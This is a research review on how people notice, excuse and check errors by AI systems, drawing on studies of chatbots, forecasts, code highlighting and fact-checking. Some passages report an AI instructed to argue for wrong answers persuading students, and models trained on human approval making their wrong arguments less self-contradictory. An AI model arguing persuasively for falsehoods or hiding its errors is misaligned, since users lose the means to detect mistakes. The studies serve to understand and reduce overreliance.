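*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used an AI system to check proofs from three runs of Claude Opus. The checker flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two of the paper's authors, who have mathematical training, confirmed 26. It had faulted the other three for omitting a case that the proposition did not require. Claude then replaced all 26 with acceptable proofs. The two authors also reviewed a random 18 of the 371 unflagged proofs in one group. Because they spent most of their effort on proofs the checker had flagged, the results reveal a lot about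 its false alarms but little about errors that both it and a human reader might miss.

Human graders' marks are not a perfect standard either. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts graded 840 solutions by 14 models to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. An automatic grader's average marks for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. The researchers think the automatic grader may detect details that human graders overlook, but it also missed some high-level errors of logic. The two could agree on a model's average mark without catching the same errors in each solution.

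*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that an automatic grader sometimes gave high marks to solutions that had all the sections and lemmas in the marking scheme, even though the central claim was false. In one solution, several correct steps surrounded a rewritten condition that did not hold. This resembles the partial matching behind the Moses illusion, although here the reader was a machine and the match was to the layout of a good proof rather than the story of the ark.

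Human experts cannot always check a proof against one they already know. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level problems, some models solved known problems in ways that surprised the expert graders, one of whom had not been familiar with the correct solution. An expert in that position has to follow the argument itself, which is slower but makes them less likely to accept a wrong step just because it looks like the expected one.

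## When an error is noticed, does a near miss cost the AI less trust?

Suppose a user catches a chatbot giving Everest's height as 8,489 metres instead of 8,849. Anyone copying the figure could swap the same two digits, so the user may excuse the mistake. An answer of 89 metres is harder to excuse, because no person who understood the question would give it. If people reason this way, a near miss should reduce their trust in the AI less than a crude error would.

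A near miss could just as plausibly cost the AI more trust than an absurd error. An answer of 89 metres shows a user that the chatbot sometimes makes absurd errors, which are easy to catch, whereas 8,489 shows that its wrong answers can look exactly like its right ones, and the user may start to doubt the answers that went unchecked. Programmers' complaints about code that is almost right suggest that near misses can annoy people a great deal. The brain recordings of people reading nonsense under an AI label don't help settle the question, because they don't measure forgiveness.

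### Judging an AI as if it were a person

People judge one another partly by what they get wrong. An adult who fails a hard algebra problem may still be good at maths, but one who can't add 7 and 5 probably isn't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI in the same way, because they assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI too. They call this human projection and describe it with a simple mixture:

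perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is 0 for someone who does not project at all and 1 for someone who projects completely.

An invented example shows why failing an easy problem can reduce trust more than failing a hard one. A user thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would fail 2% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak system would fail 20% and 80%. The weak system is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem, so one easy failure raises the probability that the system is weak from 50% to 91%. It is only twice as likely to fail a hard problem, so one hard failure raises the probability to 67%. This reasoning is sound if the problems that are easy for people are also easy for the AI.

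Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about as often on problems that people find easy as on those they find hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict its success on individual problems. The participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

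Participants next saw how ChatGPT, or a human test-taker, had done on one other problem, and revised a prediction. Failing an easy problem lowered their expectations more than failing a hard one. Based on the reported slopes, this extra drop was about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for a person. People therefore applied human ideas of difficulty to the AI, but a single failure had a modest effect.

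Making the AI seem less human weakened the habit. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI system, and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a humanlike logo, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. An earlier test with a larger group showed a similar drop. By the same logic, people might be quicker to excuse a humanlike slip from Morgan than from a black box, but this experiment did not vary the kind of error.

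### Equally useless answers about babies

Dreyfuss and Raux varied the error in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each user's question to a stock question and shows the answer that the website's staff have already approved. When Dewey makes a mistake, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real exchanges for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. They recruited parents to rate how useful each answer was. They told a second group of parents that the answers were unhelpful and asked how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way, which they call the answer's reasonableness. They kept five pairs in which the two answers had the same median usefulness, 1 or 2 out of 5, but differed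 in reasonableness. The table shows three of these pairs, with median reasonableness in brackets.

| Users' question | More reasonable error | Less reasonable error |
|---|---|---|
| Which car seat is best? | Where in the car to install a seat (13%) | How to choose a brand of baby food (0.5%) |
| Is chicken salad safe during pregnancy? | Salad is healthy if you wash the leaves (23%) | Undercooked chicken liver is risky (3%) |
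| How soon is it safe to get pregnant after giving birth? | When to have sex again after giving birth (24.5%) | Which days around ovulation are best for conceiving (12%) |

The 905 participants in the main experiment had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive. Everyone read three good answers and then two bad ones. For 451 people, the bad answers were the more reasonable ones in their pairs, and the other 454 read the less reasonable ones.

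After the first bad answer, people who saw a less reasonable error rated the chatbot, Dewey, about 14 percentage points less likely to answer a random parenting question correctly than people who saw a more reasonable one. They also trusted it less, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale. Overall, the less reasonable errors caused an 80% larger fall in expected performance and a 75% larger fall in trust. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot (p = 0.045), but these were only about 15 and 6 people.

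These results support the idea that people penalise an AI less for errors a person might make. However, most of the "reasonable" errors were still plainly off the subject, and parents thought a human was unlikely to make them, with median estimates of 13% to 24.5%. The experiment compared odd answers with odder ones, so it didn't test whether people penalise a wrong digit less than an absurd number.

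Participants also had to work out which answers were wrong. Someone skimming the reply about chicken salad would read "Absolutely, salad can be a healthy and nutritious choice during pregnancy!" and might take it as a yes. That person would have no reason to lose trust, because they would have overlooked the error rather than excused it. Dreyfuss and Raux warned the parents who rated usefulness that some answers might look useful at a glance. They told the other participants only that quality could vary and that they should read carefully.

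A smaller problem is that the more reasonable answer scored higher on usefulness, on average, in all five pairs, by 0.14 to 0.57 points out of 5. None of the differences was reliable, and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis.

The reasonableness ratings directly measure how excusable an error is, because the parents who gave them knew that the answers had failed. But the researchers measured the trust of a different group of people. The experiment shows that some errors are easier to excuse and reduce trust less, but it doesn't show that anyone kept their trust because they had excused an error.

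Dreyfuss and Raux don't call the reaction a mistake. Users know little about how a chatbot works, so judging it by human standards may be the best they can do. In Dewey's case, those standards misled people. The same matching process produced both the odd errors and the understandable ones, and most of Dewey's answers were useful.

### Failing an easy task

An experiment on diagrams seems at first to contradict the one on parenting. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's results, so they could not overlook its overall error rate.

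Participants next bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, someone who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert each average bid into a level of confidence.

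| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors lowered the bids only slightly. By this calculation, the drop in the tool's success rate from 90% to 50% would have lowered bids by 20 cents, but they fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so their bids probably also reflected doubts about their own skill.

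Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, but found no reliable difference. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.16). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 3 cents, the same amount bids fell when the number of failures rose from one to three. Participants' expectations of AI in general fell slightly more after easy failures (p = 0.036), which agrees with the predictions people made about ChatGPT and maths. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after easy failures than after hard ones when the tool had failed half the time.

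The two experiments need not conflict, because they varied different things. Anthis and colleagues varied which tasks the tool failed, while Dreyfuss and Raux kept the parents' question the same and varied how strange the wrong answer was. A wrong answer can be a near miss or absurd whether the task is easy or hard. For 7 + 5, "13" is a near miss and "Tuesday" is absurd. For a difficult integral, a lost minus sign is a near miss and a soup recipe is absurd. People may care more about how strange the answer is than about how difficult the task was.

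Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation for their result, which is that people may put up with a tool that fails in an unhumanlike way as long as they know when it will fail. In their study, all the failures fell at one end of the complexity scale, and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, so the pattern was easy to see. They expect errors without a visible pattern to reduce reliance more, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, near misses could damage trust, because users who cannot see which answers are wrong will struggle to learn when to expect errors.

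### The same mistake by a machine and a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argue in *Algorithm Aversion* that people are less lenient with machines than with each other. If that is right, people won't excuse an AI's error just because a person could have made it too. In their example, a driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would shrug off their own bad decision, but many would hesitate to trust a GPS again if it had made the same one.

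Dietvorst and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who watched or made forecasts saw the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the true result.

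The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. But people who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The true result appeared beside each forecast, so the errors were hard to miss.

People don't necessarily start out distrusting algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, but acknowledge the evidence that people return to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, writes that aversion to algorithms is especially pronounced after people have seen an error.

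None of this shows whether small errors reduce trust less than large ones. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a relevant 2020 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. Its title states that people reject algorithms in uncertain fields because they have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", meaning that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before.

Suppose, for example, that people's displeasure with a forecast is the square root of its error. A miss of 1 point then causes 1 unit of displeasure, a miss of 9 causes 3 and a miss of 16 causes 4. The first point of error adds as much displeasure as the seven points between 9 and 16. A near miss still causes less displeasure than a large error, but far more per point of error.

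The same assumption explains why people might abandon the better forecaster. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 points the other half. The person's average error is larger, at 4.5 points, but their errors cause an average of 1.5 units of displeasure, compared with 2 for the algorithm's. In a field where nobody can predict perfectly, people could prefer a person who is occasionally exactly right to an algorithm that is always slightly wrong.

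Forecasts differ from chatbot answers in two ways that could affect how people react to a near miss. People expect a forecast to be off by some amount, whereas a date or a dose is either right or wrong. The statistical models also gave only a number, without a fluent argument for it.

### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests what happens when a chatbot does argue for its errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Students answered them and then discussed five with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

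In some conditions, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often they switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

| Student's view before the last conversation | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
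| Confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The results for unsure students come from two experiments with 123 and 128 people. The results for confident students come from a third experiment with 420 people, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random. Half of them saw only a hint instead of having a conversation and are not included in the table.

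Without feedback, the assistant's four wrong answers did not reliably reduce its influence. With feedback, its influence fell sharply but did not disappear. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% of the unsure students would have switched by chance. The actual figure was 61%, which is clear evidence that the assistant could still persuade them after giving only wrong answers. Among the confident students, 21% switched, compared with about 3% expected by chance, but the group was small and the difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.067).

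This lasting influence doesn't necessarily mean that the students excused the earlier errors. Feedback had shown them each one, but the last conversation was about a new question and included a new argument. The argument seems to have mattered, since only 6% of confident students who had received feedback followed a hint given without an argument by a source that had always been wrong.

Jones and colleagues also asked students why the assistant had been wrong. This measures excusing more directly than trust does, because an honest mistake is easier to forgive than a deliberate one. Students who had received feedback on an assistant that was always wrong rated the idea that it had made errors 5.7 out of 7 on average. They gave 5.9 to the idea that someone had instructed it to mislead, which was true. Four errors in a row had made them suspect bad faith about as much as incompetence.

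A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and its results fit the idea that people hold errors against machines more than against people. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. Among those advised by GPT-5, 90% adopted its last answer if it had been right four times, and 55% did if it had been right only twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

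The researchers did not tell participants who was advising them. Almost everyone recognised GPT-5 as an AI, but about half of those with a human adviser thought that person was an AI too. GPT-5's success rate also had more room to drop, since it won 83% of its first disagreements and the human advisers won 50%. So the difference may have little to do with what people believed about their adviser.

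Each question had only two possible answers, so no error could be closer to the truth than another. Most of the wrong answers were plausible, because students who answered the questions in advance got only 47% right. The experiments therefore show how repeated, plausible errors affect an assistant's influence, but they include no crude errors for comparison.

### From one noticed error to the next answer

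Someone who trusts a chatbot less may check its next answer, or may stop using it and so have no later answers to check. The parents who chose the articles over Dewey were doing the latter.

None of these experiments measured whether noticing one near miss makes people check later answers more. Raux (2024) planned to study something close to this in *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, the registration for Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. The plan was to look for cautious behaviour among people who went on to use Dewey, such as asking test questions or starting with low-stakes ones. For confidentiality reasons, however, the researchers could see only whether participants had used the chatbot, not what they asked it.

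Jones and colleagues came closer, although they told students not to use outside sources, so any extra scrutiny had to come from thinking or from questioning the assistant. They predicted that students who had seen the assistant make mistakes would consider its later claims more carefully. If so, a bad record should make false claims less persuasive by a larger margin than true ones. The first experiment did not find this. Compared with students whose assistant had always been right, those whose assistant had always been wrong were harder to persuade, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Changes in their confidence even went in the opposite direction from the prediction (p = 0.042). They seem to have become more suspicious of everything the assistant told them, whether true or false.

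Students may have thought harder about claims from an assistant that had been right half the time. Their changes in confidence favoured true claims over false ones more than those of students whose assistant had always been wrong (p = 0.023). Jones and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people can dismiss an adviser who is never right but have to weigh each claim from one who is sometimes right. They advise caution, because true claims had no advantage overall. Chatbot users are more likely to meet a single near miss after a long run of good answers, which neither assistant's record resembles.

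## What makes people check a plausible answer, and does checking find the error?

To catch an error that nobody can spot just by reading, someone has to decide to check the answer, and the check has to find the error. Most experiments record only whether people ended up with the right answer, so their results don't separate these two steps.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded enough to separate whether people check an answer from whether checking finds the error. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question first and was wrong half the time. Half of its answers came with three links, which participants could open, but they were not supposed to search the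 web themselves.

When Theta was wrong and supplied links, people opened at least one of them a quarter of the time. Of those who did, 37% gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Out of every 100 wrong answers with links, people therefore checked and rejected about 9, rejected another 18 without opening a link, and accepted 73.

If everyone had opened a link and done as well as those who did, they would have rejected 37 of the 100. If only a quarter had opened one but every check had worked, the figure would have been 43. Failed checks thus did at least as much damage as missing ones. (This assumes that opening a link made the difference. People who open links may simply be more careful.)

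### Who decides to check

If plausible errors prompted people to check, they would check wrong answers more often than right ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people, who each answered six questions with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave wrong answers to three of the questions, which the researchers had taken from common mistakes in search results. For example, it named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. French Guiana does have the most, but it is a French territory rather than a country, and the correct answer at the time was Suriname. Participants could use any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

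The chatbot's accuracy had no reliable effect on whether people questioned it further, visited an ordinary web page or consulted another AI tool. Habit mattered far more, with 82 of the 199 participants visiting ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but they rated their trust after the experiment, which might have changed it. People also visited more web pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

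Many participants said afterwards that they had checked answers that sounded wrong. Judging by the records, though, the wrong answers seldom sounded more wrong than the right ones. Since the chatbot gave hardly any absurd answers, we can't tell from the experiment whether such answers would have prompted more checks. The participants were probably also unusually willing to check, because many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

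Kim and colleagues' participants differed from one another in much the same way. Of the 308, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. An explanation also made people less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, 65% of people wrote down a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

Yazan and colleagues also gave half their participants a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" These participants agreed with wrong answers more often, but they did not check less. The researchers stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66 in log-odds, against 0.72 for wrong answers) and narrowly missed significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree whether the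 answer was right or wrong.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

The table shows how often people rejected Theta's answers by giving the opposite one. The values of d′ and c are calculated from these averages.

| What came with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 21.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 17.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
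| Links | 26.6% | 31.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 20.1% | 23.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to match what people already believed, and its right answers looked suspicious.

Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers alike, mainly by raising their criterion for rejecting an answer. Links are one of the few remedies that seem to have raised sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because people rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. When there was no explanation, people with links spent about 11 more seconds on a right answer and 30 more on a wrong one. But people with links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and adding an explanation undid much of the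 benefit.

Of the people who opened a link, 63% still gave the wrong answer, perhaps because some of the linked pages didn't contain the information needed to settle the question. The pages were real and mostly accurate, but the researchers had found them by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. The claim was plausible, but the contradiction was crude, and anyone could find it without outside knowledge. People rejected answers with contradictory explanations 30% of the time, and wrong answers with consistent explanations 17% of the time.

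People did not spend reliably longer on the contradictory answers or open more links, so the contradiction may have put some of them off the answer without making them check it. The evidence is limited, because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would have led people to reject right answers too.

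Contradictions did prompt people to check answers in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant noticed that it had given both 2008 and 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer. But people check more than usual when talking to a researcher. Participants looked at sources 64% of the time in that study, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

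When an answer is slightly wrong but consistent, readers have no contradiction to alert them to the error. When Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, the models' arguments for wrong answers became less contradictory, so readers may lose this warning sign while the errors remain.

### Arguments for and against

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with search results. Each of 80 people judged whether 20 claims were true or false, half of them true and half false. Other people had written the claims to be as deceptive as possible. Sixteen participants saw only the claims, and the others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, or some combination. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

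| Material shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Here d′ measures how well people's answers distinguished the claims ChatGPT got wrong from those it got right, including in the groups that never saw its verdict. It is calculated from the group averages.

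Seeing explanations for both sides instead of one raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, so it reduced overreliance. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right, and d′ hardly changed, which means people had become more willing to go against ChatGPT's verdict without getting better at telling when they should. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy would drop from 74% to about 69%.

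Small errors can be hard to catch by reading ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim. For example, one claim ranked Joe Torre third in history for wins as a baseball manager, when he was actually fifth. ChatGPT repeated "third" in its argument for the claim and wrote "fifth" in its argument against, citing Wikipedia both times. Readers who didn't know the answer had to choose between two equally fluent sentences, and some chose the wrong one.

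People who caught a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. This accounted for 41% of the correct judgements in the group that saw only an explanation. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so most errors don't seem to have prompted a closer look.

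The Wikipedia passages were the safer aid, but slower. People took about 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1 minute with an explanation, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (73% and 74%). With both, they took 2.7 minutes and did not do reliably better than with either alone. With only 16 people in each group, small differences in d′ mean little.

### Slowing down without catching the error

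A check can fail even when the evidence is on the screen. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people short passages, each with a question and an answer supposedly from an AI system. Each passage contained the correct answer, and participants had to say whether the AI had found it. The wrong answers were real mistakes made by a language model or by people who had misread the text.

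Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95%) but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52%). They were not guessing, since guessers would also have rejected about half of the right answers. They could often tell right from wrong (d′ was about 1.66, higher than in any group Si and colleagues tested) but were very reluctant to reject an answer (their criterion was 0.78).

They also spent reliably longer on the wrong answers. Some may have sensed a problem and reread the passage to check, while others may have found those passages harder to match with the answer. They still approved just under half of the errors. The figures do not show whether they spent the extra time on the errors they caught or on those they missed.

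Explanations did not reliably help people in this experiment. On the same set of questions, people judged correctly 73% of the time with no explanation and 68% with one from ChatGPT. People who trusted the AI less did better, but half of its answers were wrong, so a general tendency to reject them would have helped.

Feeling unsure doesn't always stop people from accepting a wrong answer. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's wrong verdicts misled people who were rating the truth of statements, even though they were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the model.

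### Checking with the web or another AI

The check that Yazan and colleagues' participants reported most often was looking for agreement between sources, but those who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, perhaps partly because the web contained the same errors. For example, the chatbot said that Venezuela has the second-highest plant diversity in South America. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia list also put Venezuela ahead, so someone who compared the two would have found agreement and stopped checking. In Nahar and colleagues' second experiment, people rated slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale even when accurate results were usually available.

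Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with another AI tool instead, because people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall. But this link was reliable only when the chatbot had been right, so there is little evidence that a second AI helped people catch errors. Individuals were also no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual. People who tend to consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

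Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" was a better sign of how well people would do. People who knew more of these terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do reliably worse when it was right. Yet they did not check more often, so their advantage may have come from judging the evidence better.

An AI fact-check can also introduce new errors. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment on political news headlines. The model correctly identified most of the false ones. But its verdicts did not consistently help people tell true news from false, according to *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025). In some cases the verdicts made people trust true headlines less and believe dubious ones more.

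### Disclaimers, hints and highlighted words

Developers can also change how an answer appears on the screen. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three such changes on 400 people. They answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a disclaimer, a third saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got hints that left out the final answer.

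These changes generally made people follow less of the AI's advice, good as well as bad, which suggests that they became more suspicious but little or no better at telling the two apart. Only the disclaimer helped people choose when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions. This partly agrees with the small gain from the warning in Nahar and colleagues' first experiment. The hints made people rely more on themselves but also take significantly longer. The puzzles in hard-to-read fonts also showed that taking longer doesn't guarantee better answers.

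Highlighting the words a language model was uncertain about had the least effect on reliance, perhaps because that uncertainty is a poor guide to errors. It reflects how many other words could have come next, so it can be high for a harmless choice between synonyms and low for a false date.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) shows the same problem in code. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex, an earlier code-writing model, complete three short programs and compared two ways of highlighting the results. The first marked code to which the model had given a low probability. For the second, they asked other programmers to fix the code and marked whatever at least four out of six had changed.

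A test with 30 programmers compared two methods of highlighting code. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted 0 to every result. The first method highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return", while the second highlighted exactly that 0. The second method helped people finish faster, and the first gave no benefit over code without highlighting.

Even the better method did not mark every error. With the 0 removed, the program passed all the researchers' tests but still failed in one unusual case. Highlights based on earlier corrections can't mark an error that the earlier programmers overlooked, and near misses are the errors they are most likely to overlook. The lack of a highlight might even reassure the next reader.

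### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt quick acceptance by adding a delay or an extra step, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos argued in 2021 that such designs can reduce overreliance. But overreliance could just as easily fall because people become more suspicious of the AI, without judging its answers any better.

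Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing any advice because they thought it would make people engage with the task, so they had no comparison group that skipped this step. The pathologists and the West Point cadets also all answered first, again with no comparison group. Some of them still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but how much this helps them catch a small error probably depends on how exact their own answer is. Someone who guesses that Everest is about 8,500 metres high would immediately reject an answer of 89 metres, but an answer of 8,489 would seem to confirm the guess, even though the true height is 8,849. A doctor who writes down "2.0 mg" before reading the draft note has an exact dose to compare, so it would be much easier to notice that "20 mg" is different.
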